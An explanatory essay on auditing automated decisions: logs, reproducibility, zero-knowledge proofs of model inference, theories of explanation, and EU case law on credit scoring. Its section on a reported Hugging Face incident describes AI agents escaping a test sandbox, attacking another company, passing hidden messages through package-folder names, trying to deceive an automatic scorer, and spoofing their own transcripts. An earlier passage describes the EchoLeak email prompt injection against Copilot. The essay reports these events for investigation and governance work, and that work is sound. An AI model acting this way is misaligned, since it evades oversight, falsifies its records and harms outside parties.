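| System documentation and access | Exact versions, seed, temperature, change logs and, in serious cases, access to the model itself | Did a recent update introduce the fault? |
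| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | What was in the shopping cart when the agent paid? |

The last row includes information that most people wouldn't consider part of a log. For example, if an agent works through a browser, screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues note that some of this information exists only on the user's computer, so the developer may have to ask for it.

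They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack but do not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as an intrusion and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. To judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, they would also need the change logs for its defences.

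*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent", and public databases rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when its agents escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the limits of its evidence.

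The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages, by creating folders whose names contained the text. METR traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and established that roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

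It also reconstructed the purpose of the attack. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and they were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. In its own technical report, OpenAI traced the messages to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that these transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some transcripts ended early, and others were missing parts that had been erased when the agents' working environments were reset.

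The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators worked out the action times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July.

More seriously, the agents had tampered with the record. Some had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such substitutions. All the ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a better forgery would have been harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. If an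 agent can write to a log, reviewers need separate proof that the log is genuine.

METR could not rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's earlier list of what an independent inquiry into such incidents needs included full transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. METR got the interviews and most of the transcripts. It could describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but it could not test whether the main model would have attacked Hugging Face if, for example, its task had been possible.

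Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, had even less evidence. It could examine its own servers, but OpenAI held the agents' transcripts. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the transcripts.

### What the law requires organisations to keep

The EU's AI Act will require logs for systems it classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring tools. *Article 12*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, monitoring the product after its sale, or supervising its operation.

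Article 12 requires a system's functioning to be traceable, but it does not mention reruns. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. There is no comparable list for lenders, so a lender's log could satisfy the article without a seed or a copy of the old weights, although other parts of the Act may require some of this information.

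Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers, meaning the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. They must keep them for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs with the documents that law already requires, so a bank may have to hold them for longer.

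Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, but the EU postponed them in July 2026. *Article 113* of the Act now sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

Financial markets have had stricter rules for years. High-frequency trading firms use algorithms to send large numbers of orders at great speed. *High-Frequency Algorithmic Trading Technique and Final Provisions*, a chapter of a 2016 EU regulation, requires them to record the details of every order immediately after submitting it, in a prescribed format, and to keep the records for five years. The text that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, publishes also requires trading venues to keep order data for at least five years, in a machine-readable form and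 on a common template. This includes the data that link an order to the resulting trade.

With these records, a regulator can follow an order from one firm to another without running anybody's algorithm, but can't tell why the algorithm placed it. A common format and a link between the parties' records would have saved the Hugging Face investigators much of their work, since they had to match messages to transcripts and estimate the times themselves. The comparison is limited because an order has a few standard fields, while an agent's transcript can contain anything.

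### Cost, privacy and retired models

Storage is the smaller part of the cost of keeping all this. A thousand-token answer takes up a few kilobytes, and an agent transcript of five million tokens is about 20 megabytes of text. The lender's whole model consists of four numbers and a threshold. The weights of a model the size of Qwen3-235B take up roughly 470 gigabytes at two bytes each, but one copy is enough for every decision made with that version.

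Deterministic processing slows down every request that uses it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* frames the issue as which parts of a system need to be deterministic to meet a given governance requirement, and with what trade-offs. An operator could reasonably reserve exact repeatability for decisions with serious consequences and keep ordinary logs for the rest.

Reading the record can be the largest expense. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days, mostly because it needed AI agents to read transcripts that were too long for people. Those agents made mistakes, and the investigators took a while to notice some of them.

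Privacy is a stronger objection. Prompts can contain medical details, passwords and information about people who never used the system. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Short retention protects users, but a person who learns after two months that an agent misused their data may find the evidence gone.

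Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a limited period, and for longer if an investigation begins. For agents that handle something risky, such as money, the longer period would apply from the start. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. This is a sensible compromise for harms that somebody notices quickly. A lender should keep records of a credit refusal for at least as long as the applicant has the right to complain. It can keep the three input values without every document behind the application, but a false entry is then harder to trace.

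Developers also retire models, sometimes because they are dangerous, but retiring a model does not require deleting it. OpenAI encrypted its research model, which could allow supervised access later, and Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use sensitive models on the developer's premises. The developer would also have to preserve the surrounding software. If the original type of chip is no longer available, the reviewer may have to accept an output that matches the original within a tolerance.

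A business that rents a model over the internet has less control, because the weights belong to the supplier. It can save its own prompts, settings and outputs, but it can rerun an old decision only if the supplier still offers that exact version. A lender that relies on such a model should settle access to old versions in the contract, before an applicant complains.

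## How can a reviewer check the process when the model is secret?

Lenders often treat their scoring formulas as trade secrets. A reviewer who receives only a description of the formula, or a copy the lender supplies after a complaint, has to trust that it matches the formula the lender used. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, proposes a way for an operator to remove this doubt. Before making any decisions, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It can later prove that a particular output came from that model without revealing the model.

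### Why not publish the code?

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to hold an operator to account. Even experts struggle to predict from code alone what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show only the training method, while the rule that decides cases is in the weights. A reviewer who has both the code and the weights still cannot tell whether the operator used them in a particular case. The operator may also have changed the rule by the time a reviewer has studied the disclosed version, as happens with spam filters and search rankings.

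Disclosure can also do harm. Tax evaders who learn which entries trigger an audit will change them, and the data behind a credit decision are private.

A reviewer often doesn't need to see the code because the operator can prove the facts that matter without disclosing it. The article focuses on what it calls procedural regularity, which requires the operator to apply the same rule to everyone and to choose that rule before knowing whom it will affect. Each decision must also be reproducible from the rule and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random choices.

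### Sealing the lender's model

The simplest commitment uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. If the lender publishes the hash of its model in January, it cannot pass off a different model as the original in June.

A hash alone would not keep such a small model secret. There are only about 1.6 billion ways to choose four weights between −10 and 10 with one decimal place, and a computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. The lender therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it.

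The lender would normally let someone check this commitment by handing over the file and the random number. That may be acceptable with a judge, but not with a competitor. The lender can avoid this problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For the lender's formula, the mathematics is short. Suppose the lender seals each weight separately in a Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen:

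C(w, r) = g^w × h^r

Here w is the weight, r is a secret random number, and g and h are public numbers. The computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. The number r hides the weight. As long as the lender does not know how to write h as a power of g, it cannot feasibly find a different weight that fits the same commitment.

Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their weights, and raising one to a power multiplies the weight inside it. Anyone can therefore run the lender's formula on the sealed weights. Multiplied by ten to make them whole numbers, the starting value and weights are 10, −5, 8 and −1. For the refused applicant (income 2, missed payments 2, years at address 4), the reviewer calculates:

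C(10, r₀) × C(−5, r₁)² × C(8, r₂)² × C(−1, r₃)⁴ = C(12, R)

To the reviewer, the four commitments on the left are just long, meaningless numbers. The lender then reveals 12 and R, which is r₀ + 2r₁ + 2r₂ + 4r₃, and the reviewer checks that g^12 × h^R equals the left side. If it does, the sealed weights give this applicant a z of 1.2, and the lender has not revealed any of them.

The exact score still reveals information about the secret model. Four applicants with sufficiently different data could compare their z values and solve four equations for the four unknown numbers. To prevent this, the lender can use a longer proof that shows only that z was above 0.

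The scheme works only if everyone sees the same commitment. Otherwise, the lender could give each applicant a different one and invent a model to fit each refusal. The lender must also publish the commitment somewhere that prevents backdating. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a proposal for auditing government access to encrypted data under secret rules, uses a blockchain (a shared public ledger) for this. The commitment should also cover the threshold and the program that counts missed payments, or the lender could change those instead of the weights.

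Lotteries need a further safeguard. A saved seed lets a court repeat the draw for a university place, but an official could have run the draw many times and kept the seed that favoured a friend. One remedy is for the operator to commit to a seed first, then combine it with a number nobody could have predicted at that point, such as the result of a later national lottery.

### What the proof leaves open

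A valid proof shows that the lender applied its committed rule to the stated inputs. The proof would still be valid if one of the two missed payments belonged to another customer, or if the rule penalized people for being 55. It also doesn't explain why the lender refused the applicant. Kroll and colleagues accept this limit and call it a separate challenge to ensure that a decision procedure "is well justified or relies on sound reasoning".

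Some legal requirements are precise enough to prove in the same way. Their example is a credit rule that ignores race. If the lender's formula had a term for age, the lender could open only the commitment to that term's weight and show that it was zero. Another feature might still stand in for age.

Proofs can also cover how an owner trained a model. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system in which regulators choose the guarantees they want. So far, the system has worked only for logistic regression, the type of model the lender uses.

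### Proofs for large models

A proof about a neural network has to cover billions of multiplications, as well as steps such as rounding that the Pedersen method cannot handle by itself. Progress has been fast. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that an early system, zkCNN, took 88 seconds to prove one output of an image classifier with 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). A later system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

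In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for models whose weights are secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open 400-billion-parameter model. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second.

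Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes another system from the same month, and the start-up Attestable published figures for a third in August.

| System | Largest model tested | Speed on one GPU | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 110 tokens a second | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 44 tokens a second | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
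| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 5 to 8 MB | under 1 second |

The systems differ in what they prove. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text, and does not check random sampling. Sable covers every token of a reply, the random choices and the point where the reply stops. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits open models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that by mid-August Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests.

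FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same text. That is too much to prove every chatbot reply, but an operator that has kept the inputs can generate a proof only when somebody complains. If people contested one decision in a thousand, proofs at FlashProve's rate would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing bill. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

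Floating-point rounding is a more awkward problem, since it can make the same model give different answers on a busy server. FlashProve and Sable avoid it by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which produces a slightly different model. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the whole-number version scored 81.8% and the ordinary version scored 83.2%.

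Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that providers do not run these whole-number versions, so an honest provider may be unable to prove a genuine answer. A provider can solve this by using the whole-number version to answer users. A benefits agency could reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for decisions it can prove. But it has to adopt the whole-number version before its first decision, because a later proof about a different version would not show which version produced the disputed answer.

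Agents add another gap in what a reviewer can check. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) observe that existing proofs for language models cover only the calculation behind a single model call. A provider that runs the agent's tools could therefore give the model an invented search result, and the proof for the model's next step would still be valid.

### Cheaper checks

A reviewer who accepts statistical evidence can avoid most of this computation. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the operator commits to the model's intermediate results, and verifiers recalculate a few of them at positions the operator could not predict. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a similar sampled check took 12 milliseconds to verify. Generating a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. However, the sampled proof includes some of the model's weights,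 which the operator may want to keep secret.

TOPLOC, another method, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values while the model writes. A verifier with the same model runs the text through it and checks that the fingerprints match, within a tolerance for rounding differences. Song notes that fingerprint checks require the weights, the full prompt and sometimes the random seed. A regulator might get these, but a customer will not.

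Sampling works well against an operator that cheats on a large scale. If a fraction f of the calculation is false and the reviewer checks k random parts, the chance of finding at least one false part is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the work is falsified, 50 checks have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false part. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model changes most of the calculation, so the checks will almost certainly catch it. But if only one part in a thousand is false, the chance falls below 5%. An official who wants to reverse a single decision may need to change only one word of the output.

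Song's own system combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and works on the floating-point model that the provider actually runs. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. These checks are therefore better evidence about a provider's general conduct than about one disputed answer.

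Operators can also use hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. noze points out that this is already available, and that an ordinary log shows that somebody called a model but not which weights produced the output. The reviewer has to trust the chip's maker, and Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for its H100 chip.

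### Experts and altered inputs

A court can instead appoint an expert to inspect the model under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests at stake. A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove, but an expert with full access to the lender's system would notice that it uses years at address, and could test whether the program that counts missed payments works properly.

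Inspection is slow and expensive, and the applicant has to take the expert's word for what the model contains. The expert also needs to know that the lender has handed over the right file. If the lender has published a commitment to the model, the expert can check this by hashing the file together with its random number and comparing the result with the commitment. This costs almost nothing, so even an operator that cannot afford zero-knowledge proofs for a large model could publish a hash of each version before using it.

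Query access lets the affected person submit altered inputs to the model and see how the output changes. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls this "counterfactual interrogation" and wants people to have a right to it before they go to court. Stewart argues that someone told only that their risk score was 0.73 can neither verify the score nor produce evidence against it. With query access, the refused borrower could discover the effect of years at address and ask the lender to defend it, without understanding the formula or hiring a cryptographer.

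Stewart presents this as a way to test a model without requiring the company to disclose how it works. But testing a simple model can reveal how it works. If the lender shows exact probabilities, the borrower gets 0.7685 with two missed payments and 0.5987 with one. These correspond to z values of 1.2 and 0.4, so a missed payment has a weight of 0.8. Two more well-chosen queries would reveal the rest of the formula. The lender could show only approvals and refusals, or limit the number of queries, but either would make the test less informative. Stewart suggests that licensed representatives carry out the queries in high-risk areas.

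Query access also depends on the lender's honesty, since the lender could answer test queries with a more lenient model than the one it uses for real applications. It could rule this out by attaching to each answer a zero-knowledge proof tied to the same commitment as the original refusal.

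## Is a mathematical account that reproduces the output a sufficient explanation?

A mathematical account that reproduces the output is a sufficient explanation if the reviewer can tell from it what the output depended on. Anyone comfortable with school algebra can tell this from the lender's formula. A computer can use the weights of a large neural network to reproduce an output exactly, but nobody can tell what the output depended on by reading those weights. When the explanation is for the person affected, EU law also requires that the person be able to understand it.

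### Explanation as derivation

The lender's formula and the applicant's three values fully specify the calculation, so anyone who has them can derive the same z of 1.2 and the same refusal. A verbal account such as "your payment history counted against you" is harder to check because it fits many different calculations.

The philosopher Carl Hempel held that an explanation should derive what it explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* sets out his deductive-nomological model, in which an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, including at least one law of nature that the argument needs. ("Nomological" roughly means "lawful".) For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars on a given night by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's earlier position and velocity. Hempel held that a derivation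 like this helps people understand why something happened by showing that it was to be expected.

The refused loan fits this pattern if the formula and threshold count as the laws and the applicant's values as the initial conditions. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply the same pattern to a much larger neural network, which sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. To explain one grade, they would list the network's 18 layers and their connections, every weight, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that selects the most probable grade. The grade follows from these premises. Adding premises does not make a valid argument less valid, so on this view an output remains just as explainable as the network grows, although the explanation becomes harder for people to understand. Erasmus and colleagues therefore think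 that many calls for "explainable" AI are calls to make existing explanations easier to understand.

They treat the network's accuracy separately. In testing, the network agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across the four grades. They explain that figure by citing the training procedure and the training images, because the derivation of a single grade doesn't show how often such grades are right.

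Critics can object that a lender's formula is not a law of nature, since the lender could change it tomorrow. Hempel's account of explanation required laws, and he never found a satisfactory way to tell them from accidental truths. One of his accidental truths was that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, which does not explain why any particular member is. The lender's formula describes past refusals, but while it is in force it also determines what would happen to people who have not applied yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology and economics have many generalizations with exceptions or limited scope, and some philosophers hold that these can explain things whether or not they count as laws.

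### Minimal and maximal explanations

Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, argues that researchers have concentrated on a "minimalist" conception of explanation, in which an explanation is an account of a decision that a particular group of people can understand. Such an account normally covers which input features affected the result. A "maximalist" conception also includes the mathematical and technical process that produced the decision.

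Kasirzadeh gives the example of Nora, a competent candidate whom a company's hiring software rejects. A minimal explanation might be that Aron, who had a very similar CV but had stayed longer in earlier jobs, was accepted. Nora could ask for a maximal explanation, which would include the choices made in building the software. The company had to represent her as a set of numbers, which left out anything it could not measure. It also had to choose what the software would predict. If staff turnover is expensive, the company may define a good employee as one who stays a long time, which helps to explain why the software rejected a good candidate. The maximal explanation would also include the training data and the model's statistical assumptions.

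Some mathematical facts explain a decision without causing it. A mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Kasirzadeh argues that the mathematics of optimization similarly helps explain why a scheduling program gives nurses the shifts it does.

This conception asks for more than an account that reproduces the output, since the lender's formula does not show where its weights came from.

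Kasirzadeh accepts that lay people may not follow a maximal explanation, and that giving one may be pointless when little is at stake. But it is easier to shorten a full account than to recover the technical choices from a thin one. This is a good reason for an organisation to keep the full account, but a weaker reason to count everything in it as an explanation of one decision. Kasirzadeh's full account includes the proof that backpropagation, the usual method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, is mathematically correct. That proof holds equally for Nora and Aron, so it cannot explain why the software preferred one of them, whereas the company's definition of a good employee can.

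### What a derivation can get wrong

Philosophers have found arguments that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this derivation explains why the shadow is that long. We can derive the pole's height just as validly from the length of the shadow, the angle of the sun and the same laws, but that derivation doesn't explain why the pole is that high.

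The lender's formula also runs in both directions. A reviewer who knows that z is 1.2, that the applicant earns 2,000 euros a month and has lived at the same address for four years can solve for the missing value:

0.8 × (missed payments) = 1.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.6

A reviewer could calculate from an applicant's score that the applicant missed two payments, but the calculation would not explain why, because the score did not cause the applicant to miss them. This problem is easy to solve for software because a program performs its steps in a known order, and a reviewer can require the derivation to follow that order.

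Irrelevant premises cause more trouble. Wesley Salmon gives the example of an argument that men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so John Jones does not become pregnant. Henry Kyburg's example is that table salt dissolves in water whenever a witch has touched it with her wand. Both arguments are valid and their premises are true, but the pills and the wand made no difference. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation with an irrelevant premise is worse but still an explanation, and that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way a magic wand is.

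A further problem arises when somebody produces the formula after the decision. Suppose the lender wants to hide its use of years at address and gives the applicant this formula instead:

z = −1.0 + 1.1 × (missed payments)

With two missed payments, z is 1.2. The invented formula reproduces the disputed score exactly, but so would countless other formulas. It would also mislead the applicant into thinking that a higher income could not help. Reproducing one output is therefore weak evidence that the lender used a given formula. The reviewer needs either an independent record of the model, such as a commitment the lender published beforehand, or other applicants' scores to test the formula on.

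### Four numbers and eleven million

A person can work out the lender's z in under a minute. The mammogram system uses a standard design called ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights and performs roughly 1.8 billion multiplications for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need 57 years to repeat the calculation by hand. A computer can repeat it in a fraction of a second, but a reviewer who sees it produce the same grade again learns nothing about which part of the image mattered.

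Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". They name four mathematical properties that affect how hard a model is to follow.

| Property | Lender's formula | Mammogram network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: equal changes in an input have equal effects | Yes, each missed payment adds 0.8 to z | No |
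| Monotonic: raising an input always moves the output the same way | Yes | No, a brighter pixel can raise or lower a grade's probability, depending on the other pixels |
| Continuous: a tiny change in an input never causes a jump | Yes, until the lender applies the threshold | Yes, until the program picks the most probable grade |
| Number of inputs | 3 | About 150,000 for a standard colour image |

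The test behind these properties is whether a person can simulate the model in their head, at least in part, by predicting how a change in an input would change the output. Selbst and Barocas consider this a very basic kind of understanding, but one that any other kind requires. The lender's formula passes because a person can use each weight to predict how a change in that input would affect the result for any applicant. Nobody can make such a prediction from a single weight deep inside the network. To find out whether a bright patch in the mammogram affected the grade, a reviewer has to change the patch and run the network again, and each run shows only the effect of one change to one image.

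Recalculating a result is different from knowing what it depended on. The philosopher James Woodward holds that a successful explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. A record of one calculation does not show this.

Researchers know every weight of a network, can measure every step with perfect precision and can repeat any experiment, yet they do not understand the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this as a strange position for a science. Every network has what they call a "straightforward explanation", a complete trace of the calculation for one input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives output y for input x, but it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They link understanding to compression.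 The equation for a pendulum is much shorter than a list of its positions and also predicts new ones, while a trace is as long as the calculation and covers only one input.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), accepts the trace as a valid and falsifiable explanation, but finds that a trace treats each input separately and offers no general principle. It also notes that small changes to individual weights usually leave a network's performance unaffected. Many of the exact numbers in a trace could therefore have been slightly different without changing anything a reviewer cares about, which is close to Salmon's complaint about irrelevant premises.

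Peter Railton, another philosopher of science, tried to defend complete accounts of this sort by treating them as an ideal. On his view, everyday explanations explain by conveying part of an "ideal explanatory text" that contains every relevant cause and law. Nobody has such a text for a traffic accident, but a full trace of a model's computation comes close to one for its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises doubts about whether a text can be the ideal if it is too complex to use and full of irrelevant detail, and about how information that nobody can grasp could produce understanding. Experience with neural networks supports these doubts, since researchers can trace a network's computation in full and still not understand it.

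Researchers have made progress in interpreting small networks and parts of large ones. But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes interpreting networks with billions of parameters as an unsolved problem.

### Readable but baffling

A short formula can also leave a reviewer puzzled. Suppose the lender replaced years at address with the number of letters in the applicant's email address, because borrowers with longer email addresses had repaid more often. The formula would still have four numbers, and a reviewer could still predict whom it would refuse, but nobody would know why the length of an email address should matter or whether the pattern was a fluke.

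Selbst and Barocas call such a model nonintuitive and complain that laws and technical methods deal almost entirely with inscrutability, which a clear description of the rules solves. A reviewer of a nonintuitive model also needs to know why the rules are what they are, and more detail about the finished model will not reveal that. Selbst and Barocas suggest looking at how the developers built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Kasirzadeh would include much of this information in a maximal explanation.

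Requiring developers to use only features with an obvious link to the outcome would make models easier to judge, but intuition is a poor guide to what is true. Selbst and Barocas point out that real causes of human behaviour can be as odd as correlations, since sleep, mood and food all affect what people do. A familiar story about why a feature matters can also be false. "People who stay at one address are responsible" sounds better than a story about email addresses, but a lender would need data to support either, and a reviewer who asks for that data is asking the lender to justify the model as well as explain it.

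### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European judgment on these questions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court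 found this explanation inadequate. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK then went to the Administrative Court of Vienna, where it emerged that the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal. Either the refusal was based on a different score, or something else had happened that the agency had not explained.

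The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose. Each item would have let CK check something different.

| Item on the expert's list | What CK could have checked |
|---|---|
| The personal data processed, such as date of birth, address and sex | Whether the agency had the right facts about her |
| The mathematical formula | Whether the calculation gave the stated score |
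| The value she received for each factor | Which factors lowered her score |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Whether the agency had put her data in the right band |
| Scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Whether the agency really used this formula |

The comparison scores would show that the invented credit formula is wrong. It matched the refused applicant's score, but it would fail on another applicant with two missed payments, four years at one address and an income of 5,000 euros. The lender's real formula gives this person a z of −0.3, so the loan is granted, while the invented one gives 1.2, the same as for the refused applicant. A false formula is unlikely to match a year of scores.

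The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it. Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company does not meet its duty to explain by merely handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible.

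That objection is about whether the reader can understand the formula. The Court did not find that a formula is inaccurate or incomplete, and its wording does not rule out a company supplying one with a plain explanation of what it means. The Court also did not decide whether a formula as short as the lender's would count as complex.

Under paragraph 61, a company must describe the operations, however complex, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used that data.

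Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Similarly, the lender might tell the refused borrower that it considered income, missed payments and years at address, and would have approved the loan without the missed payments. This is close to Woodward's idea of explanation. It takes one sentence instead of a page of algebra, but the borrower cannot tell from that sentence whether it is true.

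The Court dealt with the contradictory score in paragraphs 64 and 65. If the agency had withheld the profile it really used, CK could demand it under her right of access to her data. The agency also had to explain how it obtained the result behind the refusal, and why that result differed from the one it had sent her. A good reason for refusing the contract would not have met this duty. Unlike the duty of public authorities to give reasons, this part of the GDPR requires an account of what actually happened.

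Paragraph 74 requires a company to show an alleged trade secret to the authority or court, and it applies the same rule to other people's data. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. The expert's comparison scores are an obvious candidate for this procedure because they are other people's data.

The same formula can therefore fail as an explanation to CK and still be valuable evidence for the Vienna court. Paragraph 59 applies the GDPR's rule that companies must communicate with people in clear and plain language, which a court-appointed expert does not need. Without the formula and some scores to test it on, the expert could not have reliably checked whether "equal weighting" was true.

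Under the judgment, a company's explanation must be short enough for an ordinary person to understand and must describe the process actually applied. This is difficult for companies that use large networks, and the Court did not discuss what they should do if no short description is accurate.

### Since the judgment

Later decisions have mostly concerned companies that disclosed too little. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment directly, found a company's disclosure inadequate, and held that trade secrets cannot override data protection rights unless a court has weighed the two.

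In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a fine of 492,000 euros against a financial company that had rejected credit card applications automatically. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the company had answered applicants' questions with boilerplate. Berlin's regulator had fined a bank 300,000 euros for a similar failure in 2023, before the judgment. Regulators evidently use "explain" and "justify" as loosely as researchers do. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes the Berlin commissioner as saying that companies must "justify" automated decisions comprehensibly, although the complaint was that the bank had not been transparent about a rejection.

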